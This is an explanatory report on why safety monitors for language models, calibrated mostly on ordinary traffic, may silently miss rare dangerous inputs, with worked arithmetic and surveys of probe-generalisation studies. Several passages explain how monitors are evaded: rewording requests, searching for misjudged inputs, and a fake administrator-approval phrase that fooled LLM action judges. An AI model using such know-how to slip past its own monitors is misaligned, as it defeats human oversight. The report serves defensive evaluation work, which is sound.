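# Whether safety monitors calibrated on ordinary inputs can be trusted on rare dangerous ones

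## How safety monitors are fitted, calibrated and scored

A safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Developers of large language models use monitors to catch people seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and increasingly to catch the model itself taking unauthorised actions. An alarm can block an answer, divert the request to a less capable model, or send the conversation for closer review.

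Almost everything that reaches a widely used model is coding work, homework, office prose and chat, so developers have plenty of this ordinary material for building and testing a monitor. They then rely on the monitor for dangerous inputs, which are rare and may look quite different. How far good behaviour on ordinary inputs justifies that reliance depends on how the developers used those inputs.

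### Probes, text classifiers and anomaly detectors

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes roughly matched medium-sized language models at spotting conversations that could lead to significant harm, using about a millionth of the computation.

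A text classifier reads the words instead, and is often a language model itself. McKenzie and colleagues built two sorts. For one, they removed a language model's final layer, attached a linear classification layer and trained the whole thing on labelled examples. For the other, they left the model as it was and gave it the conversation with two possible continuations, one calling the situation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes. The relative probability of the two continuations served as the score. (Asking the model outright had often produced a refusal.)

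An anomaly detector works from a description of what is normal. Axelsson's paper on detecting computer break-ins, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), defines anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. The alternative in that field, signature detection, looks for patterns that someone wrote down in advance. Anomaly detection might catch an attack that nobody has described yet. One weakness is that an attacker may gradually teach the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

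Leading developers already run monitors on live traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports monitoring for misalignment whenever the externally deployed model is used with tools.

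### One request through a linear probe

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the procedure for Google's Gemini models. The model splits a request into *n* tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At one layer near the middle of the network, each token *j* has a list of activations, **x**ⱼ. The probe holds a list of weights, **w**, of the same length. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and averages the totals over all the tokens:

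f = (1/n) Σⱼ **w** · **x**ⱼ

It then adds a constant, *b*, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the score, σ(f + b), is above the threshold, τ, the monitor raises an alarm.

This example uses two activations per token, though a real model has thousands. Let the weights be 2 and −1, let b be −0.5, and let a request have three tokens with activations (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The weighted sums are 0.5, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. Adding b gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. The request therefore sets off the alarm if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

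Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b. Developers collect requests, label each one harmful or benign, and adjust **w** and b to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a request with score s, the penalty is −ln(s) if the request is harmful and −ln(1 − s) if it is benign. A harmful request that scores 0.73 gets a penalty of 0.31, while one that scores 0.01 gets 4.6, so training strongly discourages confident mistakes, but only on the examples in the training set. Training does not set the threshold, which someone must choose afterwards.

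### What "calibrated on ordinary inputs" can mean

The phrase covers at least three practices, which differ in how much dangerous material goes into the monitor.

Most often, developers train a probe or text classifier on benign examples and previously collected harmful ones. The benign training data of Kramár and colleagues included random traffic from a Google product and "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Their harmful data included attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled, and synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several exchanges. Anthropic built the cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 similarly. It started with a set of exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to mimic the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) that worried it most, and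 kept adding attacks from automated testers. The training data for such a monitor includes dangerous examples, but only of kinds its developers had seen or thought of.

A monitor's threshold can be set using ordinary traffic alone, even when its weights were trained on other data too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares several monitors trained on labelled exchanges, each with its threshold set so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This is a sensible way to limit how often harmless users are refused and to compare monitors fairly, but it would produce a threshold even for a monitor that missed every attack. Kramár and colleagues instead chose theirs using separate data that included both attacks and benign prompts.

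Sometimes developers use no dangerous examples at any stage. An anomaly detector may learn what is "normal" from benign inputs alone. Developers may also fit a representation map only on ordinary text. Such a map translates one model's activations into another's, so that a probe built for the old model can keep working with the new one. In that case, they have observed only that the translation error is small on ordinary text.

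A monitor's calibration set is the examples that developers use to set its threshold or to check its probabilities. "Calibration" can refer to either task. In statistics, a monitor is well calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 80% of the requests that score 0.8 are dangerous. A threshold does not need this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If developers squared every score and the threshold, the same requests would raise alarms, although 0.8 and 0.64 cannot both be the probability that a given request is dangerous. The distinction mattered when McKenzie and colleagues wanted to pass uncertain cases to a stronger classifier. Their probes' probabilities were imperfect, so they picked the cases nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5.

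Probabilities that are accurate on one dataset become inaccurate when danger is more or less common. McKenzie and colleagues tested on sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Suppose a probe were perfectly calibrated on such a set, so that a score of 0.99 meant odds of 99 to 1 that a request was dangerous. If only one request in a million were dangerous and nothing else changed, the same score would mean odds of about 99 to a million, or a probability of about 0.01%.

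### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Take ten benign requests that a probe scores at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85, and four dangerous ones that it scores at 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that trigger an alarm. Recall, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of dangerous requests that do. Both depend on the threshold:

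| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| 0.65 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.42 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Each row is an operating point, meaning the monitor's recall and false-positive rate at one threshold. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve, which runs from the point where the monitor flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. An earlier version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), illustrates the trade-off between recall and false positives with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also wrongly flags Rudolph the reindeer.

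AUROC, the area under that curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random dangerous request scores above a random benign one. In the example, the dangerous request scores higher in 37 of the 40 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.925. But a deployed monitor runs at a particular threshold, where it can still miss many dangerous requests despite a high AUROC. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues, which gives some tokens more weight than others, averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

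All these figures measure the monitor's performance on the requests used to compute them. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers fitted or calibrated a monitor and the inputs it receives in use. Suppose attackers change their phrasing, and four new dangerous requests score 0.08, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.33. At the threshold of 0.65, the false-positive rate is still 10%, but recall drops from 75% to zero. The AUROC also falls to 0.325, but only someone who has the four new requests and knows they are dangerous can calculate this.

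Evaluators of intrusion detectors faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. One study reported encouragingly low false-alarm rates, but Axelsson raised the objection that the systems' developers had trained on data very similar to the later test data. Kramár and colleagues took some care to avoid this. They set thresholds on benign prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on benign coding traffic. They also trained on short prompts and tested on prompts of around 900,000 tokens. No single monitor did best across all their test sets.

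### Ten dangerous requests in ten million

Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests a day and that 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 100,000 false alarms. If its recall is 90%, it adds 9 true ones. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are true, where *p* is the proportion of dangerous requests, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate:

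share of true alarms = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

With p at one in a million, this comes to about 0.009%, or one true alarm in roughly 11,000. The published abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. With a false-positive rate that low, the monitor in the example would still raise about 5,000 false alarms a day, more than 500 for every true one.

Axelsson worked through the same arithmetic for a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and has two intrusions, each touching ten records. A detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point. The detection rate has little influence on the share of genuine alarms. At the stricter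 false-alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowers that share only from 66% to 58%.

Two-stage designs make false alarms less of a problem because a stronger classifier checks what a lightweight probe flags. According to *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's two-stage system adds only about 1% to computation. The second stage cannot catch a dangerous request that the probe missed, because it never receives that request.

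If recall in the example fell to zero, the daily total would drop from about 100,009 alarms to about 100,000, a change too small to notice. Even if each benign request independently had the same 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the daily total would have a standard deviation of about 315, and real traffic is less regular than that. The share of harmless requests among those that pass without an alarm would also barely change, falling from about 99.99999% at 90% recall to about 99.9999% at zero recall. Axelsson also noted that when intrusions are rare enough, the absence of an alarm looks reassuring whatever the detection rate.

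This is a silent failure, a miss that leaves the monitor's visible statistics, such as its alarm rate and confidence, looking normal. The four reworded requests in the earlier example scored between 0.08 and 0.33, the same range as most benign requests, so an engineer who checked the individual scores would have found nothing odd. Engineers quickly notice when a monitor crashes or suddenly flags half of all traffic. But a monitor that has lost its recall can still produce the expected number of alarms, so the loss may go unnoticed until someone tests it on dangerous inputs.

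A large fall in the number of alarms can mean that a monitor has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or only that it has become more permissive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, with a retrained classifier, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. In the biology case, Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful content and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which gives evidence about recall that the 85% figure does not.

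## Why low error on ordinary inputs does not bound error on rare ones

A monitor's average error over all traffic combines its error rate on benign inputs, e_b, with its error rate on dangerous ones, e_d. If p is the proportion of inputs that are dangerous,

average error = (1 − p) e_b + p e_d

Suppose p is one in a million. Missing every dangerous input (e_d = 1) adds only 0.000001 to the average error, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9999% of the time. e_d cannot be larger than the average error divided by p, but using the average error to guarantee that a monitor misses at most 10% of dangerous inputs would require an average error of at most one in ten million, including false alarms. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would by itself make the average error about 5,000 times too high.

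Developers could measure the two error rates separately, but only if they had dangerous inputs to test on. Without them, developers have to argue indirectly that the monitor does so well on ordinary inputs that it has probably learned the correct rule, which works everywhere. The strength of that argument depends on which wrong rules would have done equally well on the same inputs.

### A linear score with one badly fitted weight

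The question has an exact answer for linear scores. Suppose the correct score for any input is a weighted sum of its activations, **x**. The score might be a rating of how much harm a request could do, which varies a little even among harmless requests. Developers fit their own weights on benign inputs, and D is the list of differences between their weights and the correct ones.

For an input with activations **x**, the fitted score is wrong by D'**x**, the sum of the products of corresponding entries of D and **x**. The squared error is (D'**x**)² = D'(**xx**')D, where **xx**' is the matrix of products of every pair of activations. Let S_b and S_d be the averages of **xx**' over benign and dangerous inputs, called second-moment matrices. Then the mean squared error is D'S_bD on benign inputs and D'S_dD on dangerous ones.

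To compare the two, write u = S_b^(1/2) D. The benign error becomes u'u and the dangerous error becomes u'Mu, where

M = S_b^(−1/2) S_d S_b^(−1/2)

The ratio of the second to the first is at most the largest eigenvalue of M, and equals it when u points along the corresponding eigenvector. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) proves the same limit for any function that is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks, and shows that it is tight.

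Take two activations, with S_b = diag(1, 0.0001) and S_d equal to the identity matrix. On dangerous inputs both activations have a mean square of 1. On benign inputs the second has a mean square of only 0.0001, so it hardly moves. Let D = (0.01, 1), meaning that the first weight is nearly right and the second is off by 1. The errors are:

- on benign inputs, 0.01² × 1 + 1² × 0.0001 = 0.0002
- on dangerous inputs, 0.01² × 1 + 1² × 1 = 1.0001

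The error is about 5,000 times as large on the dangerous inputs, and since M is diag(1, 10,000), it could have been 10,000 times as large. An error of 1 in the wrong direction would lower the score of the request in the earlier worked example from 0.73 to 0.5, just low enough for a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 to miss it.

If the second activation were zero on every benign input, its weight could be wrong by any amount without changing the benign error, and no finite ratio would exist. This is why *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) describes linear learning under distribution shift as impossible without added assumptions, meaning that no estimation method is guaranteed to approach the correct weights, even with unlimited data.

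The largest eigenvalue gives the worst case, but Hay and Sharon also calculate a milder, typical case. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected ratio is the average of M's eigenvalues. With two activations, that is still 5,000.5. With 5,000 activations, one with an eigenvalue of 10,000 and the rest with eigenvalues of 1, it is only about 3. Random noise in the labels does produce errors of this kind in a plain least-squares fit. But developers often add a penalty on large weights, which most strongly shrinks the weights that ordinary data barely determine, so a weight that matters only for dangerous inputs may end up near zero. Attackers can also search for inputs on which this particular monitor is badly wrong, rather than picking directions at random.

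The derivation relied on the assumption that the same weights are correct for both kinds of input. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) lets the correct weights differ, so its error bound includes an extra term for the squared difference between them, weighted by the covariance of the new inputs. Collecting more ordinary data does not reduce that term.

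### Density ratios and inputs outside the support

A more general bound does without the linear assumption. It uses the density ratio r(x), which is how much more likely an input is among dangerous inputs than among ordinary ones. The average error on dangerous inputs equals the average over ordinary inputs of r(x) times the error, so

error on dangerous inputs ≤ (largest r) × (error on ordinary inputs)

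Suppose that one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs but half of all dangerous ones, so it is 5,000 times as common among dangerous inputs, and that no other kind has a larger ratio. An error rate of 0.1% on ordinary inputs then gives a bound of 500% on dangerous ones, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. For a bound of 10%, developers would need an ordinary error rate of 0.002%. (Dividing by p in the mixture argument gives the same bound, with "ordinary" meaning all traffic and r equal to a million.) Reweighting ordinary data to imitate dangerous data depends on the same ratios, and when they are very uneven, a large dataset can have a tiny effective sample size.

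The ratio is also finite only if ordinary traffic already contains every kind of dangerous input, even if more rarely. *Engression* (2023), a paper on extrapolation, notes that a bounded ratio rules out test inputs outside the support of the training data. If the text alone determines whether a request is dangerous, no request can be both benign and dangerous, so the ratio between the two groups is infinite. The monitor that never raises an alarm is an example, since it makes no errors on benign inputs and errs on every dangerous one. The bound is more likely to be useful when the training set includes attacks, or when developers are fitting something other than the label, such as a representation map.

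Error on ordinary data does not limit a monitor's error on inputs outside the support of that data. For example, a rule could agree with the correct labelling rule on every input in the support of the benign data and give the opposite label everywhere else. The two rules would have identical error on any ordinary dataset, however large.

Quite simple networks can behave like the second rule, even though it looks contrived. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove this for two-layer networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs scaled to length 1, they construct a network that outputs zero on the whole training distribution but reaches values as large as they choose near a point some distance away. Adding this network's output to a monitor's score would not change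 the score on any ordinary input.

The second rule does not have to contain a bump either. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the function sin(x) between −π and π, where a polynomial can fit as well as a repeating wave. For instance, the thirteenth-degree Taylor polynomial stays within 0.00003 of sin(x) over that interval, but at x = 4π, where sin(x) is 0, the polynomial is over 14,000.

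These constructions prove that a bad rule with a perfect record exists, but not that training will find one. In practice, though, training has often found rules that do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes three networks with different activation functions that fitted their training range almost exactly. All three diverged from the true function immediately outside that range, in ways that depended on the activation function rather than on the shape of the target. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on printed ones. The network did fairly well on seven of the ten digits and badly on 6, 7 and 9. The paper's explanation, which resembles the linear case, is that a network fails when test inputs use feature directions absent from its training data. Safety probes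 also lose accuracy on unfamiliar requests, though the size of the loss varies considerably.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Perhaps the shift between the two sets of inputs can itself be measured. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study classifiers that developers fit in one setting, the source, and use in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that has to work for a new user. Let H be the set of classifiers the developers could have chosen, such as all linear probes at one layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

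target error ≤ source error + ½d + 4√[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

Source error is the ordinary error rate, which developers can estimate from labelled ordinary data.

The term ½d measures how much the source and target settings differ with respect to classifiers in H. Any two of those classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. Counting disagreements requires no labels, which is the main attraction of this measure.

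The square-root term accounts for having only m unlabelled inputs from each setting. V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is, and for a linear probe it is one more than the number of activations. For a probe on 4,000 activations, with δ at 5% and 10 million unlabelled inputs from each setting, the term is about 0.46. With 1,000 inputs from each, it is about 31, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Bounds of this type are notoriously loose, so these figures mostly reflect the proof technique rather than how a real probe would perform.

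The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If no classifier in H works in both settings, λ is large and low source error is not evidence of low target error. Measuring λ requires labelled target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the most relevant case for their subject, which is reasonable for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is. For a monitor, treating λ as small means assuming that some probe at that layer catches dangerous inputs nobody has seen yet.

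The part of the bound that is estimated from unlabelled data is also harder to obtain for a monitor than for a spam filter. For a spam filter, a new user's inbox provides an unlabelled sample from the target. If a monitor's target is dangerous inputs, someone must find them and recognise them as dangerous, which is the same as labelling them. If the target is all deployed traffic, unlabelled inputs are plentiful, but the bound limits only the average error over that traffic, and dangerous inputs make up one part in a million of it.

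The bound also doesn't rule out complete failure by a monitor that never raises an alarm. Let benign inputs be the source and dangerous ones the target, and suppose that H also contains a perfect monitor. Then λ and the silent monitor's source error are both zero. But the two monitors agree on every benign input and disagree on every dangerous one, so ½d is 1. The bound therefore allows a target error of 100%, which is the silent monitor's actual error, but it allows the same for every other monitor in H. Dong and Ma similarly observe that this divergence will be large whenever some function can tell the two settings apart. A good set of candidate monitors contains such a function, so its divergence will be large.

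A change in the labelling rule is even harder to notice, because the inputs can look the same as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this with systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the correct answers changed but the distribution of inputs did not, density ratios failed to detect the change. Under a shift of 5% severity, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of inputs the system answered. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

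### Guarantees with an added shift term

Other results start from a guarantee that holds without a shift and add a penalty for the shift. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) does this for AI agents that send email, move money or edit files. A language model judges each proposed action before it takes effect, and a gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Ray sets the threshold so that the judge misses at most a fraction δ/H of violations at each step, where H is now the number of steps in an episode. If violations in deployment are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning the order of the examples carries no information, the average chance of an unsafe episode is at most δ.

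An attacker can break that assumption by changing the text that the judge reads, for example by inserting up to a fixed number of tokens, while the action itself stays the same. Ray's bound becomes

chance of an unsafe episode ≤ min(1, δ + Hη)

where η is the largest rise in the miss rate that such an attacker could cause at any threshold.

Ray describes the starting guarantee as calibrated under "benign" conditions, meaning only that no attacker was present. The calibration examples are labelled violations, and harmless traffic alone would not supply δ. The bound also covers only disguised versions of violations like those in the calibration set, within the attacker's budget, so it does not cover new kinds of violation.

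In Ray's experiment, adding a 16-token claim that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rate by 0.2 to 0.6 for 8 of 11 judges at a threshold of 0.5. Even if η were only 0.2 and δ were 0.05, the bound would reach its maximum of 1 within five steps. The guarantee needs an upper limit on η, but a single attack can establish only a lower limit. If someone did prove that η was below δ/H, a stricter threshold would restore the original guarantee but block more actions. A threshold that blocks every action also satisfies the guarantee, and every judge in Ray's calibration test ended up with such a threshold when δ was 0.05.

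*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for false alarms. If a detector of AI-written text is guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most α in one setting, its rate in another is at most α plus the total-variation distance between the two settings. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two settings give to any single event, and it is 1 if no input can occur in both. The paper adds that the bound gives a usable number only if someone can justify an upper limit on the distance, which a small sample from deployment cannot do without further assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues had avoided a version of this distance for much the same reason.

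### When extrapolation is provable

A monitor does not necessarily fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the correct rule has enough structure, ordinary data can determine how it applies even to inputs unlike any in the data.

Dong and Ma prove this for additive rules, which compute a score by adding up a separate contribution from each feature. Suppose requests have two features, the subject (software or chemistry) and the form of help (an explanation or step-by-step instructions). If software explanations should score 0.1, software instructions 0.6 and chemistry explanations 0.2, an additive rule that matches these scores must give chemistry instructions 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7, even if the training data contain no such requests.

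The theorem has two conditions. Every feature value in the new data must have appeared in training, and the training values must not fall into separate groups that never mix. Training data with only software instructions and chemistry explanations would fail the second condition, even if the new data contained no other topics or formats. The score for chemistry instructions could then rise by any amount, and the score for software explanations fall by the same amount, without changing either observed score. When both conditions hold, the error ratio is at most 2/λ₂ times the largest density ratio of any single feature value, where λ₂ (unrelated to the λ above) approaches zero as the groups separate.

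A second theorem covers d continuous features. If each feature has the same distribution in both settings and every pair is jointly Gaussian, the error ratio is at most d divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 2/0.1 = 20, no matter how the features combine in the new data.

Dong and Ma also ran a simulation in which the true rule was additive. An additive model and an unrestricted network had almost the same error on the original distribution, 0.00100 and 0.00105, so nobody could have used that error to choose between them. On the new distribution, the additive model's error was 0.00118 and the unrestricted network's was 0.01235, about ten times as high.

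Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized, and additivity is a strong assumption for a safety monitor. A chemistry explanation and a set of software instructions may both be harmless, while instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because they combine chemistry with instructions. If the correct score for chemistry instructions were 3 instead of 0.7, the additive rule would be badly wrong on the dangerous input.

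*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) relaxes additivity by allowing interactions between attributes, provided that the observed data cover all the interactions that exist. With 20 attributes that are each present or absent, and no interactions among more than two of them, models with equivalent features on the 211 combinations with at most two attributes present would also have equivalent features on the remaining million or so. This guarantee fails if three attributes together have an effect that isn't explained by the attributes individually or in pairs.

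*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* proves that ReLU networks quickly become linear in any direction away from the origin. They will therefore get most nonlinear rules wrong far from the training data, but they can provably learn a linear rule if that data is diverse enough. *Exactness at Inference* extends this guarantee to rules made of several linear pieces, provided that the network can represent the rule and that every point where the rule bends lies within the training region. A harm score that stays flat over ordinary traffic and starts to rise only beyond it would violate the condition on bends.

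Monitors can also work where no theorem guarantees it. *CARE* (2026), a paper on safety checks for medical summaries, moved thresholds for controlling omissions from one medical dataset to another. The violation rate stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. Violation rates had been well below the target before the transfers, which left room for some deterioration. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) reports a similar result for robots, with a safety limit of 5%. The median violation rate among executed actions stayed between 3.8% and 4.4% under three moderate shifts, but rose to 8.7% when one test parameter went beyond its calibrated range and to 11.2% when it went further. Both results suggest leaving a margin for mild shifts, though neither test used inputs chosen to defeat the system.

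### Checking the assumptions for a monitor

Developers can measure S_b from ordinary traffic and use it to limit how large the error on a single input can be. If the correct score is linear, the squared error on any input **x** is at most the benign mean squared error multiplied by **x**'S_b⁻¹**x**. In the two-activation example, this multiplier is 10,000 for the input (0, 1), so the squared error could be as high as 2. The actual squared error is 1. A developer can calculate the multiplier for each input as it arrives, without knowing whether the input is dangerous. When the multiplier is large, low error on ordinary inputs puts only a loose limit on the error for that input.

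S_d is harder because it requires dangerous examples. Three hundred attack prompts, each reduced to one averaged list of activations, can cover at most 300 directions in a space of several thousand, and the next attack may use a direction they don't cover. Hay and Sharon instead bring in outside knowledge through an "anchor", a function that someone can certify to be within a known distance of the truth in the new region. Moving the fitted function just far enough to bring it within that distance of the anchor never increases its error there. A stronger classifier could serve as a monitor's anchor, but only if someone had already bounded the classifier's error on dangerous inputs.

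Developers can use ordinary data to refute the assumption that a score is linear or additive, if they find a curve or an interaction, but they cannot use it to confirm that the assumption holds on other inputs. Dong and Ma's guarantee for a trained model includes a term for how closely the best model of the assumed form matches the correct labels, averaged equally over the original and new distributions. To check that term for a monitor, developers need correctly labelled dangerous inputs, and with enough of those they could measure the monitor's recall directly.

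## How probes and classifiers for harmful requests perform on unfamiliar inputs

The bounds above allow anything from perfect recall to complete failure on unfamiliar inputs, so only experiments can show how well real monitors perform. Researchers usually train a monitor on some datasets of harmful and harmless requests and test it on others. Probes have looked almost useless in some of these tests and fairly good in others.

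### Probes that missed most of a new benchmark

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe was a standard classifier trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using the model's last-layer activations at the last token of each request. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, both public collections.

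The probes were right on 98.8% to 100% of held-back examples from the same collections. Wang and colleagues then ran them on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other public datasets that contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals recall. The probes on the smallest Gemma model caught between 7.5% and 34.2% of these requests. Across all seven models the range was 0% to 43.4%, and probes on larger models did not reliably do better. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma caught none of the requests in HarmBench.

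A badly placed threshold could explain low recall alone, but not low recall together with the probes' false alarms. The probes flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of Dolly, a harmless collection they had not seen. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The Gemma probe that caught nothing in HarmBench flagged 10.2% of Dolly. If harmful requests had scored lower than before but still higher than harmless ones, a threshold low enough to flag a tenth of Dolly would have caught many of them.

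The form of the requests may be responsible. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions ("Give three tips for staying healthy"). A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would separate those two collections almost perfectly, but it would miss most of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which are mostly instructions. Recall was indeed worst for the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, at 15.2% or less.

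### How much comes from surface cues

Wang and colleagues tested how well wording alone could identify harmful requests by training a naive Bayes classifier on n-grams, which are single words or runs of two or three words. The classifier scores a request by combining how much more common each of its n-grams is in the harmful training examples than in the harmless ones, regardless of where in the request the n-grams occur. It does not use the model's activations. On familiar collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

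A probe's near-perfect score on those collections is weak evidence that it detects harm, because a classifier that counts words scores nearly as well. The comparison doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words, since two classifiers can give the same labels on a dataset using different features. Wang and colleagues compared these two only on familiar data.

Their rewriting experiment is more direct. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. The content was harmless both times and only the phrasing had changed. (One reservation is that GPT-4o's instructions called for replacements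 that look or sound like the original words, which can produce odd sentences. The probes may have reacted partly to the oddness.)

Individual words also affect the probes' results. XSTest is a set of prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless requests.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words occur in harmful and harmless prompts and so don't help to tell them apart. On types of prompt held out of training, the probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931. The best classifier that saw only the text, by counting short strings of characters, reached 0.728, so the activations supplied information beyond vocabulary.

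Much of that advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, drawn mainly from the OR-Bench benchmark. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier, and they flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are not. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench ones. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds, which seems right. They also detect some signal of actual harm, but too little to maintain their recall on the new prompts.

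### Why some probes generalise better

McKenzie and colleagues reported a much happier result. Their probes, trained entirely on synthetic conversations, averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets they had not seen. These included medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, mental-health text and attempts to provoke bad behaviour from chatbots. (One of the six, a set of tool-use conversations, was itself synthetic.)

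The studies trained their probes on different kinds of data, which probably matters a great deal. Each probe in *False Sense of Security* learned from one harmful collection and one harmless one, so it could predict the label from anything that identified the collection. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate both classes. It first generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then requests for each in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. The team discarded ambiguous examples and those where a simple word-counting classifier could rely too heavily on words such as "minor" or "trivial".

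The probe still relied on some shortcuts after the filtering. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the word "emergency" was removed. Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also used varied training data. They trained on all but one of 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, then tested on the one left out. When that was HarmBench, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of about 0.81. AUROC is not directly comparable with recall at a fixed boundary, but this result is much better than the failures on HarmBench described above.

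They raised it to about 0.91 by appending a short instruction that asked the model to classify the request, then reading the activations at the end of that instruction. The average gain across datasets was smaller, at most about 4 points. Calling the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as calling them "malicious" and "benign", so most of the improvement in ranking came from asking the model to classify rather than from naming what to look for. Even with varied training data, classifiers perform worse on unfamiliar datasets. Earlier work by Fomin, which David and Fomin cite, found that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets than on familiar ones.

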